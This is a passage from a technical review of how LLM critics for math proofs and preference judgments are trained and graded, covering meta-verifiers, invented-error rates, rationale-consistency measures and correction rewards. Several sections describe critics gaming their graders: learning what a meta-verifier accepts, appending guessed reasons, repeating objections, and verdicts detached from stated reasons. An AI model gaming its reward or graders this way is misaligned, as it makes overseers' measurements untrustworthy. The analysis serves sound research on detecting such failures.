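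Shao and colleagues also use the product to train the solver to assess its own proofs. They had noticed that the solver tended to rate its proofs correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. The solver's reward weights the proof's score at 0.76 and the self-assessment at 0.24. If a proof is worthless, the solver receives 0.24 for identifying a real flaw and scoring the proof 0, but nothing for rating it correct.

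### A gain measured by the meta-verifier

With the new reward, the average grade of the critiques on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before. If every grade is 0, 0.5 or 1, between 15% and 30% of the critiques lost marks at an average of 0.85, and between 4% and 8% did at 0.96. These figures include critiques that lost marks for inaccurate wording or a score that did not fit, not just those that invented errors. Critiques that report no flaws usually get full marks, so the share that lost marks must be higher among those that do report flaws.

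The grades improved substantially while verdict accuracy stayed the same, so verdict accuracy is a poor measure of invented errors. The result doesn't show that the score reward caused the errors, because the comparison starts with a critic already trained on that reward. The paper gives no grade from before that training, when the model may have invented just as many flaws.

A bigger concern is that the meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured the gain. Suppose that 25% of critiques contain an invented error and the meta-verifier recognises 60% of these, so it finds invented errors in 15% of critiques and misses them in 10%. If training removes only errors that the meta-verifier recognises, and the share it finds falls to 4%, the true share is still 14%. It would be even higher if the critic learned to replace obvious false complaints with plausible ones. The critic in this project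 also trained on the experts' grades of critiques, using the same reward as the meta-verifier, so it could have learned what the meta-verifier accepts.

The critic could also raise its grade by reporting fewer flaws. Reporting none would have made its scores less accurate, but it could have kept its highest-confidence objection and dropped two low-confidence ones without changing the score. That would be a real reduction in invented errors, but it would make the critique less useful to a solver that needs a full list of problems to fix. CriticGPT showed this pattern when it was trained without the search procedure, making fewer false claims but also missing more bugs. Counting the flaws per critique before and after training would show whether this happened here.

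The competition results provide separate but fairly weak evidence that the finished model rarely invented errors. In its most intensive search, the model checked each candidate proof 64 times, and the problems that experts judged fully solved were those whose proofs passed every check. If each check of a sound proof had a 5% chance of inventing a flaw, the proof would pass all 64 only about 4% of the time, compared with about half the time at 1%. This suggests that invented errors were rare on those proofs. The evidence is weak because the search could go through hundreds of candidates, and at a 5% rate it would need only about 27 sound ones, on average, to find one that passed.

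*AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a later project, gives its meta-verifier, the model that checks critiques, an expert annotation of each proof. The prompt tells the model not to grade the proof again, but to check whether the critic's verdict matches the experts' and whether the critic has added false objections. Comparing a critique with an annotation is easier than deciding from scratch whether a flaw exists, so the model probably makes fewer mistakes that the critic can exploit. The project still uses the same prompt for both the training reward and the test result. The prompt also does not count objections to anything after the first fatal error as false, so a critic that has found that error could invent further ones without penalty.

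*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes training the Nemotron models for olympiad mathematics, uses a rubric very similar to that of Shao and colleagues, but only to produce examples of meta-verification for the model to imitate.

### Labelling proofs without experts

As the solver improved, its mistakes became subtler and the experts needed more time to score its proofs. Shao and colleagues replaced them with a procedure that has three settings, n, m and k:

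1. The critic writes n independent critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that reports a flaw, the model writes m assessments of whether the flaw is real. The critique counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If at least k valid critiques give the lowest score that any critique gave, that score becomes the label. If no critique reports a flaw that holds up, the label is 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

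The assessments in step 2 make a sound proof much less likely to get a low label. Suppose n is 8, k is 2, and each critique of a sound proof has a 20% chance of inventing a flaw. For simplicity, suppose also that all critiques that invent flaws give the same low score. Without assessments, at least two of the eight critiques would report a flaw about 50% of the time, and the proof would get a low label. Now suppose each reported flaw gets five assessments, each with a 20% chance of confirming an invented flaw. A majority would confirm an invented flaw about 6% of the time, and the proof would get a low label only about 0.4% of the time.

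That figure assumes that the five assessments err independently, which is unlikely when one model writes them all. If all five are either right or wrong together about a false flaw, and are wrong 20% of the time, a sound proof gets a low label about 4% of the time. That is about ten times the rate for independent errors, but still far better than using no assessments.

A low k also helps the procedure catch flaws that are hard to find. If each critique has a 30% chance of finding the real flaw in a proof, at least two of eight will find it about 74% of the time. A majority vote among the eight critiques would usually miss it. In about 6% of cases, none finds it, and the flawed proof gets a label of 1 unless a false objection survives.

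This procedure completely replaced the experts in the last two rounds of training. The paper says that quality checks found the labels "aligned well with expert judgments", but doesn't give the rate of agreement, the number of proofs checked or the values of n, m and k. Agreement may also look better than it should if the researchers checked only labeled proofs, because the procedure leaves out proofs on which the critiques and assessments give no clear result. These are probably the proofs where the critic most needs correction.

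### A penalty based on the outcome label

In *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025) use a simple rule to penalise what they call hallucinated critiques. One model solves a problem, critiques its solution and then writes a correction. The critique's reward is the share of sampled corrections that reach the right answer, minus 1 if the rule detects a hallucination.

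The rule considers only whether the critique reports a flaw and whether the solution's final answer is right:

| Final answer | Critique reports a flaw | Critique reports no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| right | penalty | no penalty |
| wrong | no penalty; the corrections decide the reward | penalty |

h(c) is in effect a verdict reward with values of −1 and 0 instead of 0 and 1, so it fails in the same cases. It would not penalise the false complaint about 8 × 15 in the pencil solution, but it would penalise a critique that found both slips in the version that reaches 152. It also counts missed errors as hallucinations, although a critique that misses an error has not invented anything. It does give a lower score to critiques that invent errors in fully correct solutions, but so does an ordinary verdict reward.

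The ablations do not show whether the penalty reduces invented errors, because they measure only how often the final answers are right. Bao and colleagues tried three pairs of values for h(c), with the value for a hallucinated critique first:

| Values of h(c) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and 0 | 67.2% | 76.1% |
| 0 and 1 | 67.9% | 77.5% |
| −1 and 1 | 68.6% | 78.5% |

(These are the results with the larger of two bonuses for a right correction. The order is the same with the smaller one.)

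Widening the difference from 1 to 2 seems to help a little, but some of the gain may be ordinary variation between runs. The pairs in the top two rows differ only by a constant, which should not affect which critiques the reward favours, yet accuracy still changes by 0.7 and 1.4 points. The researchers did not test a version with no penalty. Another ablation removed the whole reward for critiques and lowered accuracy by about five points, but it also removed the reward for useful corrections.

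Right answers that become wrong after the critique are a better sign of invented errors, since a false complaint about a correct solution can lead the model to change it to a wrong one. This happened to 3.0% of answers with DeepSeek-Math-7B, the lowest rate among the five methods that Bao and colleagues compared, but to 6.4% with Qwen2.5-7B, the highest rate. This evidence is indirect because the model can also make a right answer wrong without a false complaint, but it gives little reason to think that the rule reliably prevents invented errors.

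### Re-solving before and after the flagged step

If a flagged step contains an error, a solver should be less likely to reach the right answer once that step is included. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, use this prediction to test a judge built by their company, FuturixAI. The judge picks the first wrong step of a solution without writing a critique. The test needs reference answers but no human graders.

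In the pencil example, a solver will usually reach the correct answer, 152, if it starts just before step 2, and 142 if it starts just after. This large drop in success supports a critic that flagged step 2. If the critic had invented an error in step 1, keeping that step would not have reduced the solver's chances of reaching 152.

Agnihotri and Kapoor took 800 failed answers by Qwen3-1.7B to problems that it mostly gets wrong. For each answer, Qwen3-1.7B tried to finish the solution four times from just before the flagged step and four times from just after it. They compared their judge with one that uses the ordinary next-word probabilities of the same underlying model, and with steps chosen at random.

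| Who chose the step | Success from just before it | Success from just after it |
|---|---|---|
| FuturixAI's judge | 13.3% | 6.9% |
| Judge using next-word probabilities | 10.6% | 6.1% |
| Random choice | 9.1% | 9.7% |

The steps the judges chose clearly did more harm than random ones. The random choices also rule out the explanation that success falls whenever a solver has to keep one more step of a failed answer. The random steps would be a better control if they came from the same parts of the solutions as the judges' choices, because errors may be more common in some parts. The difference between the two judges is small. On the 668 answers where both flagged a step, the success rate fell 1.6 points more for FuturixAI's judge (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.1).

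These averages can't give the rate of invented errors. With the company's judge, success fell by about half. Half of the flagged steps may have made the solution fail while the rest were harmless, or all of them may have contained errors from which the solver recovered half the time. The paper's claim that the flagged steps "are real errors" is therefore too strong, although many must have been.

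Four attempts are also far too few to judge a single step. At a success rate of 13.3%, there is a more than 50% chance that all four fail, even when the solution so far is sound. Telling a 13.3% success rate from a 6.9% one fairly reliably would take about 340 attempts from each point. On easy problems like the pencil one, where success might fall from seven in eight to one in eight, about ten attempts from each point would usually be enough.

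Even with unlimited attempts, the test would measure how a step affects the success rate, not whether the step is correct. Zhang and colleagues raised the same objection to training labels based on sampled continuations. If a true statement leads into a dead end, it lowers the success rate, so a critic that wrongly flags it looks justified. A missing justification may have no effect on the success rate, so a critic that rightly objects to it seems to have invented a flaw. The proof about odd numbers has this kind of gap, since the missing case n = 1 wouldn't stop anyone from finishing it.

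Like ProcessBench, the test doesn't evaluate the critic's reasons. The results also cover only failed answers, while the clearest invented errors are those reported in sound solutions. Researchers could also run the test on sound solutions, where flagged steps should cause no drop. The test could serve as an inexpensive screen for critiques whose flagged steps seem harmless, so that experts could check those first.

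### Human checks of step judgements

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's judgements of solution steps with their own. They annotated 788 steps from 75 solutions without seeing the model's labels. When the model checked each solution once, it agreed with them on 76% of the steps. Agreement rose to 89% when it checked each solution sixteen times and a majority vote decided each step. The researchers do not report how many of the disagreements were sound steps that the model had marked wrong and how many were errors it had missed.

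The vote should be especially good at removing invented errors, as long as they vary from one check to the next. If each check has a 20% chance of marking the same sound step wrong, at least nine of the sixteen will do so less than 0.2% of the time. But the vote also discards real errors that are hard to see. If each check has a 40% chance of finding an error, a majority will find it only about 14% of the time. Shao and colleagues' procedure avoids this loss by accepting a few critiques when the meta-verifier confirms them.

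Rahman and colleagues also had the model review its own checks for missed mistakes and wrongly flagged steps. They chose checks by majority vote on the final verdict, then trained critics on them with or without this review. The review raised the ProcessBench score from 66.6 to 66.9 for a critic that gives only judgements, but lowered it from 65.0 to 63.7 for one that also writes reasons. So asking a model to look for invented errors is probably not enough, and the training that Shao and colleagues gave their meta-verifier may be important.

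The study also suggests one way invented errors arise. Critics trained on checks by a model that knew the reference answer scored slightly lower (66.4) than critics trained on step-by-step votes made without it (67.5). Rahman and colleagues explain that a model finds fault with sound steps when it knows the final answer is wrong, and overlooks flawed steps when it knows the answer is right. If so, a critic that first re-solves a problem and gets a different answer may be especially likely to invent an error to explain the difference.

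None of these studies had experts grade critiques that the same critic wrote before and after training on a verdict reward, so they can't show whether the reward makes invented errors more common. If the share of critiques with an invented error rose from 15% to 25%, grading about 250 critiques from each stage would usually be enough to detect the change.

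## Audits that compare verdicts with their stated reasons

A critique can fail to support its verdict in two ways. The verdict may not follow from the stated reasons, as when a critic approves every step and then answers "incorrect", or it may follow from a bad reason, such as an invented error. A reader can detect the first failure from the critique alone, but has to check the solution to detect the second.

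Four studies from 2026 measured how often critics give bad reasons for right verdicts, and trained critics to give better reasons. Nearly all of these critics, which the papers call generative reward models or judges, read a request and two answers and decide which answer is better. They do not check mathematical steps, so the numbers below are not error rates for critics that do.

### Human reasons as a checklist

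Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared critics' reasons with those of people. They started from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences with written explanations. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points and dropped the vague ones, which left 1,000 comparisons with three to seven points each. The critic under test lists its five most important reasons and then gives its verdict. Another model matches these reasons to the human points, using each reason at most once, and scores every human point from 0 (missed) to 1 (fully covered). The result is the critic's rationale consistency:

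$$RC = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{h_k}$$

where N is the number of comparisons, $h_k$ the number of human points in comparison k, and $S_k$ their total score.

In one comparison, a user asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips, telling people to play in advance. The first answer leaves out the product name and exceeds the limit, and the second leaves out "in advance". People preferred the second answer, as did two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini. The reasons o3 gave matched three of the four human points, but o3-mini matched none because it praised the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters" and never checked the length.

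The two models had similar verdict accuracy across all the comparisons, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency.

The measure counts every human point that the critic leaves out, so the result doesn't mean that 60% of the best model's reasons were bad. A critic that gives five reasons can cover at most five of seven points. The measure also includes comparisons in which the verdict was wrong, and it doesn't directly penalise invented errors. A critic that finds three of four real flaws and makes up two more still scores 0.75.

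The human check was limited to 93 of the split explanations, which the researchers inspected and found faithful. To test the matching, they compared their matching model with a second one, DeepSeek-R1. The two gave almost identical scores, but this doesn't show that either model's scores match human judgments.

When a critic was trained with reward only for its verdicts, its rationale consistency fell from 0.251 to 0.211 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.239 to 0.168 on a separate set of creative-writing comparisons. A second critic, also rewarded for its reasons, had almost the same verdict reward throughout training, so the verdict reward did not show that the first critic's reasons were getting worse. According to DeepSeek-R1's labels, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%.

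Some of the decline on HelpSteer3 could come from the checklist. GPT-5 was told to keep only criticisms, so a critic that switches from criticism to praise loses credit even if the praise is accurate. But the decline is probably real, because the score fell further on creative writing, where the checklists include some praise.

### Right verdicts reached by luck

The human-critique study by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, attributes many right verdicts with flawed critiques to luck, since a preference has only two possible values, unlike the answer to most mathematics problems. A simple calculation shows how much luck could explain. Suppose a critic is always right when its reasons are sound and tosses a coin when they aren't. Lucky right verdicts are then exactly as common as wrong ones. If A is the critic's verdict accuracy, the share of its right verdicts that rest on unsound reasons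 is

$$\frac{1 - A}{A}$$

| Critic | Verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Unsound share predicted by coin tosses | Unsound share measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 22% | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 24% | 34% |
| RM-R1, 7B | 65% | 54% | 44% |

The fit is rough, but luck alone could account for most of the flawed critiques. (Multiple-choice questions in mathematics have the same problem, so developers of training sets often remove them or rewrite them without the choices.)

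These shares depend on a grader, and Wang and colleagues tested several ways of grading on 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand. When asked directly whether a critique was correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with their labels 73% of the time and GPT-5-mini only 49%. When the models instead compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique, agreement rose to 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 86% for GPT-5-mini. With so few cases, each figure could be off by about ten points, but the gain for GPT-5-mini is far too large to be chance. Methods that ask a small model to judge critiques without a reference may therefore be unreliable.

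### Whether unsound reasons produce worse solvers

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, used a stricter, yes-or-no test. Gemini 3 Pro read a reference explanation, picked out the factors that decided the comparison, and rejected a critique that missed them or made up reasons. The table gives some of the results on HelpSteer3:

| Critic | Verdict accuracy | Right verdicts with unsound reasons |
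|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with thinking | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-14B after a verdict reward | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |

Gemini's own score deserves little trust, because Gemini also wrote the reference explanations and did the grading. For HelpSteer3, it wrote the explanations by merging several people's comments, but for the other two benchmarks it was given only the preferred answer and had to explain the preference. Rahman and colleagues found that giving a model the final answer can distort its judgement of the steps, and something similar could happen here. When people graded 53 critiques by Qwen3-14B against the reference explanations, Gemini's grades agreed well with theirs (F1 of 0.90).

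The most interesting case is RRM-32B, a critic that its developers trained with a verdict reward. If its unsound critiques had been right only as often as coin tosses, its unsound share would have been 34%, well below the 59% measured. Even if all of its wrong verdicts also rested on unsound reasons, its unsound critiques led to the right verdict about 64% of the time. There are three possible explanations. Its superficial reasons, such as neat formatting, may correlate with better answers. Its verdicts may have depended on better reasons than those it wrote down. Or the grader may have rejected valid reasons that the reference didn't mention. The first two would be hard to train away with a verdict reward, because both earn it.

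Training with a verdict reward raised Qwen3-14B's share of unsound reasons by 7 to 9 points on all three benchmarks. The 8B model's share hardly changed, falling by about 1 point on one benchmark and rising by 1 to 2 on the others. A verdict reward can therefore make a model's reasons worse, but the size of the effect varies a lot between models.

Lai and colleagues then used the critics to train solvers. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had nearly the same verdict accuracy on all three benchmarks, but the solver trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward rose. This is good evidence that critics with similar verdict accuracy can differ in important ways.

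The paper also reports that, across critics, the share of verdicts that are both right and well reasoned correlates at 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the resulting solver, while plain verdict accuracy correlates at only 0.22 to 0.38. That gap seems to depend heavily on RRM-32B. For the other six critics, the published averages give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for well-reasoned verdicts and 0.65 to 0.81 for plain accuracy. Well-reasoned verdicts still predict solver quality better, but six critics are too few to establish such a small difference. One of the six, Qwen3-14B, is also a counterexample. After training with the verdict reward, it gave worse reasons on every benchmark, but its solver scored 59.4, slightly above the 59.1 of the solver trained by the original model.

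### Scoring reasons without a reference explanation

Reference explanations are expensive, and a valid critique may not resemble the one on file. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, therefore score a critique on its own merits. Their method, DeCert, multiplies three scores between 0 and 1 and takes the cube root:

$$Q = (\text{soundness} \times \text{coverage} \times \text{decision support})^{1/3}$$

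*Soundness* measures whether the critique describes the answers correctly and whether its inferences hold. A conclusion can't score higher than the weakest claim it depends on. *Coverage* is the share of important issues that the critique addresses. A separate model lists up to six of these issues beforehand, without seeing the critique or its verdict.

*Decision support* measures whether the verdict follows from the critique. Each criterion has a weight. For science questions, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. The method assumes the worst case for any criterion that the critique doesn't settle. If every criterion is won, lost or left out, the paper's formula reduces to the total weight of the criteria that the critique awards to the answer named in its verdict. A critique that shows one answer to be better on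 correctness and instructions, and ignores the rest, scores 0.65 if its verdict names that answer and 0 if it names the other.

One of the paper's examples is close to the work of a mathematical critic. The question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. One answer correctly gives 6.62 hours. The other converts metres per second to metres per hour by dividing by 3,600 instead of multiplying, and arrives at about five minutes. Two critiques both prefer the first answer:

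| | Critique that finds the conversion error | Critique that calls "about 5 minutes" correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 0.944 | 0.232 |
| Coverage | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Decision support | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Overall score Q | 0.981 | 0.488 |

The reasons given in the second critique for preferring the right answer are mostly about its presentation. The verdict follows from those reasons, so the critique gets a perfect score for decision support, and the problem shows only in the other two scores.

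The method's weakness is the coverage of its issue lists. Sun, Bai and colleagues checked the lists, which GPT-4o-mini generated, against human annotations of 500 comparisons. The model listed only 29% of the human issues, and only 32% of the issues it listed matched a human one. People's lists are incomplete too, but a critic trained on this score largely learns to raise the issues that GPT-4o-mini tends to list.

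### Ways to reward the reasons

All four projects trained critics on reasons as well as verdicts. Let v be 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

| Method | Training signal | What the grader compares the critique with |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | v × AP, where AP is average precision | a checklist of human points |
| Lai and colleagues | v × m, where m is 1 if the grader accepts the reasons and 0 if not | a reference explanation |
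| Wang and colleagues | v × (1 + λg), where g is 1 if the main points are similar enough and 0 if not | a human critique |
| Sun, Bai and colleagues | prefer the critique with the higher Q when both verdicts are right | the two answers and a list of issues |

Average precision rewards a critic for putting the reasons that match first. For every reason that matches a human point, take the share of matches among the reasons up to and including that one. Add up these shares and divide by the number of human points. Suppose people made three points, and the critic lists three reasons of which the first and third match. The share is 1/1 at the first reason and 2/3 at the third, so

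$$AP = \frac{1 + \frac{2}{3}}{3} \approx 0.56$$

If the second and third reasons had matched instead, the result would be (1/2 + 2/3) / 3, or about 0.39.

The difference between the other two rewards shows up in the four critiques of the pencil solution from the first section. Take λ = 1, the largest value that Wang and colleagues allow, and suppose that the grader accepts only the critique that found the mistake in 6 × 12. The GRPO advantages are then:

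| Critique | Verdict reward | v × (1 + λg) | v × m |
|---|---|---|---|
| finds the real error | +0.58 | +1.41 | +1.73 |
| re-solves the problem | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| invents an error | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| approves every step | −1.73 | −1.41 | −0.58 |

The all-or-nothing reward v × m discourages a right verdict with a bad reason as much as a wrong verdict. That is a strong push towards good reasons, but it throws away information. If the critic never finds the real error, all its critiques earn 0 and it can't even learn to give better verdicts. The additive reward still distinguishes right verdicts from wrong ones in that case, so it seems the safer choice for a weak critic. (Lai and colleagues train with PPO, not GRPO, so their advantages would be different.)

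Sun, Bai and colleagues use no reward during training. They collect eight critiques of each comparison and choose pairs for direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred text of a pair and less likely to write the other. When the verdicts differ, they always prefer a critique with the right verdict to one with the wrong verdict. When all the verdicts are right, they pair the best critique with the worst if their Q scores differ by more than 0.25. GRPO with a verdict reward would get no training signal from a group whose verdicts are all right.

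### Gains, costs and ablations

The product with average precision helped most clearly. Compared with a verdict-only reward in the same training setup, it raised the average of two benchmarks from 76.8 to 82.9 for Qwen3-14B and from 80.3 to 84.6 for a 30B model. Rationale consistency reached 0.372 on HelpSteer3 but rose only from 0.239 to 0.253 on creative writing, so the critic mostly learned to give reasons like those in its training data. A solver trained by the 30B critic scored 69.1 on creative writing, compared with 62.0 for a solver trained by the verdict-only critic.

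Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding only the reasons, and the critic then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Nebius had observed a critic that ignored its reasoning when rewarded for its verdicts, so either part can become inconsistent with the other when it earns no reward.

With the all-or-nothing reward, 29.2% of Qwen3-14B's right verdicts on HelpSteer3 had unsound reasons, compared with 46.9% under the verdict reward. The solvers it trained averaged 61.7 instead of 59.4, and those trained by the 8B critic averaged 59.7 instead of 57.6. The main drawback is that a 120-billion-parameter model has to grade the critiques throughout training, and each comparison needs a reference explanation.

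The gain from the additive reward may be smaller than the paper claims. Wang and colleagues report an average of 64.8 on seven benchmarks, against 61.6 for the same setup without a reward for reasons. But the seven scores they list average 63.4, so either the average or one of the scores is wrong. If the scores are right, the gain is 1.9 points instead of 3.2. Rewarding good reasons even when the verdict is wrong gives 62.8.

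Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training comparisons came with human critiques. In an earlier experiment, rewarding reasons on the half of the data that had human critiques and only verdicts on the other half did worse than rewarding only verdicts throughout. A meta-verifier solved the problem by learning to predict the grades for comparisons without human critiques. It has to keep learning alongside the critic, because a frozen one became less accurate as the critic's writing changed. The procedure makes each training step 26% slower for a 7B critic and 17% slower for a 32B one, if grading runs at the same time as sampling.

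DeCert uses much less data, about 8,000 preference pairs. In about 3,000 of them, both verdicts are right. Adding these 3,000 pairs raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on one benchmark from 46.7% to 52.9% and on another from 39.1% to 42.6%. Some of this gain may come from training on more pairs. The reasons also improved when scored against the human checklists of Wang, Liu and colleagues, which DeCert doesn't use for training. The base model scored 0.206, the model trained without the extra pairs scored 0.221, and the model trained with them scored 0.262.

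### What a critic could learn in order to please the grader

Rewarding a critic for its reasons gives it a new target to exploit, and Wang and colleagues saw this happen twice. At first they rewarded recall, the share of points raised by humans that the critique covers. The critic learned to write too many objections, and its benchmark results got worse. They switched to a measure that also counts precision. Late in training, the critic began to repeat the same objection, which raised its reward for reasons while its verdicts became less accurate. They then told the grader to check for repetition first.

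Average precision has a similar gap. In the three-item example, adding a false fourth reason at the end of the list leaves the score at 0.56. If the fourth reason matches the remaining human point, the score rises to 0.81. Guessing therefore never lowers the critic's score, as long as the guesses come last. The limit of five reasons applied only during testing. Applying it during training too, or subtracting something for each reason that matches no human point, would be a simple way to close the gap.

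This could also explain why praise without comparison fell to 0.05% of reasons under the combined reward. The critic may have become more careful, but it may also have learned that the HelpSteer3 checklists contain only complaints. A habit of complaining would be a serious fault in a critic that judges mathematical solutions, because many of them are correct.

DeCert's main weakness is how it scores decision support. A critique that admits the rejected answer is clearer loses 0.15, the same as if it hadn't mentioned clarity. To get the full score, it has to claim that its preferred answer is better in every respect. Checking soundness should catch false claims, but it is hard to verify whether one answer is clearer than another. Training on this score could therefore make critiques more one-sided, even though the prompt encourages critics to mention the rejected answer's strengths.

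### What carries over to mathematical steps

The same basic mechanism applies to critics that judge steps rather than preferences. "Correct" or "incorrect" is as easy to guess as "first" or "second", and a reward for the verdict alone ignores the reasons in both cases. Nothing obvious about preferences would make a critic's reasons get worse under this reward while a step critic's reasons stayed sound. The size of the effect may differ, however, especially if the step critic also has to name the first wrong step.

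Grading the stated reasons should be easier in mathematics than in preference judgments. People can prefer an answer for several good reasons, so a critique that misses the human's reason may still be right. There is much less room for disagreement about why a solution that miscalculates 6 × 12 is wrong. The reference reason could be a single sentence, such as "step 2 should give 72", so annotators who already label the first wrong step would have little extra to write.

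A checklist of flaws works only for flawed solutions. A sound solution has no flaws to list, and average precision is undefined because it would require dividing by zero. The grader can only check that the critique reports no error, so a critic that re-solves the problem, gets the same answer and writes that every step looks fine would pass.

Multiplying by v is also riskier. Wang and colleagues justify it by noting that wrong verdicts almost always came with bad critiques. That pattern may hold for human preferences, but it fails for outcome labels when a flawed solution reaches the right answer. A critic that rejects such a solution earns nothing under any of the three rewards, however good its reasons. On hard problems, where such solutions are common, developers would need better labels before a reward for reasons could help.

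In preference tests, Sun, Bai and colleagues show a critic each pair of answers in both orders and count it as right only if it chooses correctly both times. This lowers the success rate of independent random guessing from 50% to 25%. Tests of step critics could easily do something equivalent by showing a sound solution and a damaged copy separately and requiring the right verdict on both.

### Testing whether the verdict depends on the critique

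A critic's reasons can be good and its verdict right even when the reasons didn't affect the verdict. The critic may have reached the verdict before writing them. The most direct test is to edit the critique and see whether the verdict changes.

Sun, Bai and colleagues did edit critiques, but to test their scoring method, not the critic. They changed 2,000 critiques in several ways and checked whether Q dropped noticeably:

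| Edit | Cases in which Q dropped |
|---|---|
| replace evidence with made-up details | 89.5% |
| remove important points that support the verdict | 67.4% |
| reverse the verdict and leave the reasons alone | 92.0% |
| add a true advantage of the rejected answer | 16.5% |
| add true but irrelevant details | 20.5% |

The score should drop in the first three rows, while a drop in the last two is a false alarm. The method is good at recognising a verdict that contradicts its reasons, so it could plausibly be used to count decoupled verdicts. But adding a true advantage, which is harmless, also lowered the score about one time in six, so a raw count would be too high.

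They also changed an important detail in one answer and checked whether the critic's new reasons took account of the change. With DeCert, the share of critiques that did so rose from 64.5% to 88.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 87.2% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. A step critic could easily be tested the same way, by correcting the 62 in the pencil solution to 72, fixing the later steps, and seeing whether the critic still complains about step 2. This test doesn't show whether the verdict depends on the critique, and Sun, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the reasons reflect how the critic decides.

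None of the four studies tested whether a critic of mathematical steps changes its verdict when its critique is replaced. The test would require little more than a set of saved critiques. A researcher would keep the problem and solution, swap in a critique that reaches the opposite conclusion, and have the critic write only the verdict. As a control, the critic would also write a new verdict after its original critique. If it answers "incorrect" 95% of the time after either critique, the verdict doesn't depend on the critique. If the rate falls to 5% after the swap, the verdict follows the critique closely, but the critic may be accepting a planted falsehood, such as a wrong value for 8 × 15. The swap shows only whether the verdict follows from the critique, so someone still has to check whether the critique is true.

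Critics that mark every step are even easier to check, because a program can count how often a critic approves all the steps and then answers "incorrect", or rejects a step and answers "correct". Developers could also prevent these contradictions by computing the verdict from the step marks. But a critic that predicts the label "incorrect" without finding an error would then have to reject some step to earn its reward, so it could start inventing errors instead.

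## Experiments that reward critics for useful corrections

Rewarding a critic for sound reasons requires experts, reference explanations or a second model to grade those reasons. Another approach is to have the solver read the critique and try the problem again, then reward the critic if the new answer is right. This needs no new labels, because the program that checks the original answers can also check the corrections.

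Suppose two critiques of the pencil solution both end in "incorrect". One reads "There is a mistake somewhere, so check your work." The other reads "In step 2, 6 × 12 is 72, not 62." The solver makes eight attempts after each critique, and reaches the correct answer, 152, three times after the vague one and seven times after the precise one. A reward for the verdict alone is 1 for both. If the reward is the solver's success rate, the vague critique gets 3/8 = 0.375 and the precise one 7/8 = 0.875. In a GRPO group of just these two, the precise critique has an advantage of +1 and the vague one −1.

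Eight attempts per critique take a lot of compute. With one attempt each, the precise critique would do better than the vague one 55% of the time, worse 5% of the time, and the same 40% of the time. The precise critique would still earn a higher reward on average, but the reward would be much noisier.

### Three correction rewards and their biases

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, first tried this with Qwen2.5-3B on grade-school problems. They taught a solver to revise its solutions in line with critiques, then kept it fixed while they trained the critic. Let s be 1 if the original answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let s′ be the same for the corrected answer. They tested three rewards:

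$$r_{\text{refine}} = s', \qquad r_{\Delta} = s' - s$$

$$r_{\text{correction}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ and } s' = 1 \\ 0.2 & \text{if } s = 1 \text{ and } s' = 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } s' = 0 \end{cases}$$

They tracked four measures during training:

- accuracy after correction
- how often a right answer became wrong (spoiled)
- how often a wrong answer became right (repaired)
- the accuracy of the critic's verdicts

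None of the rewards improved all four. With the first two, the solver changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but hardly got better at correcting wrong answers, so the critic was too cautious. With the third, the solver corrected more wrong answers but kept changing right ones to wrong, so the critic was too aggressive. In every case, verdict accuracy rose for either right or wrong solutions and fell for the other kind. Xi and colleagues suggest that this happens because the rewards depend on the solver's answers and not on the critic's verdict.

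The payoffs suggest a more specific explanation:

| Original → corrected answer | $r_{\text{refine}}$ | $r_{\Delta}$ | $r_{\text{correction}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

For any one solution, the first two rewards differ only by a constant, which may be why they produced similar critics. Under both, a critic loses as much reward for spoiling a right answer as it gains for repairing a wrong one. Under the third, it gains 1 for a repair and loses only 0.2 for spoiling a right answer.

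Now suppose the critic can't tell whether a solution is right. If it approves, the solver keeps its answer. If it objects, the solver repairs a wrong answer with probability g and spoils a right one with probability h. With a share p of right solutions, objecting pays more than approving when

$$(1 - p)\,g > p\,h \qquad \text{or, under } r_{\text{correction}}, \qquad (1 - p)\,g > 0.2\,p\,h$$

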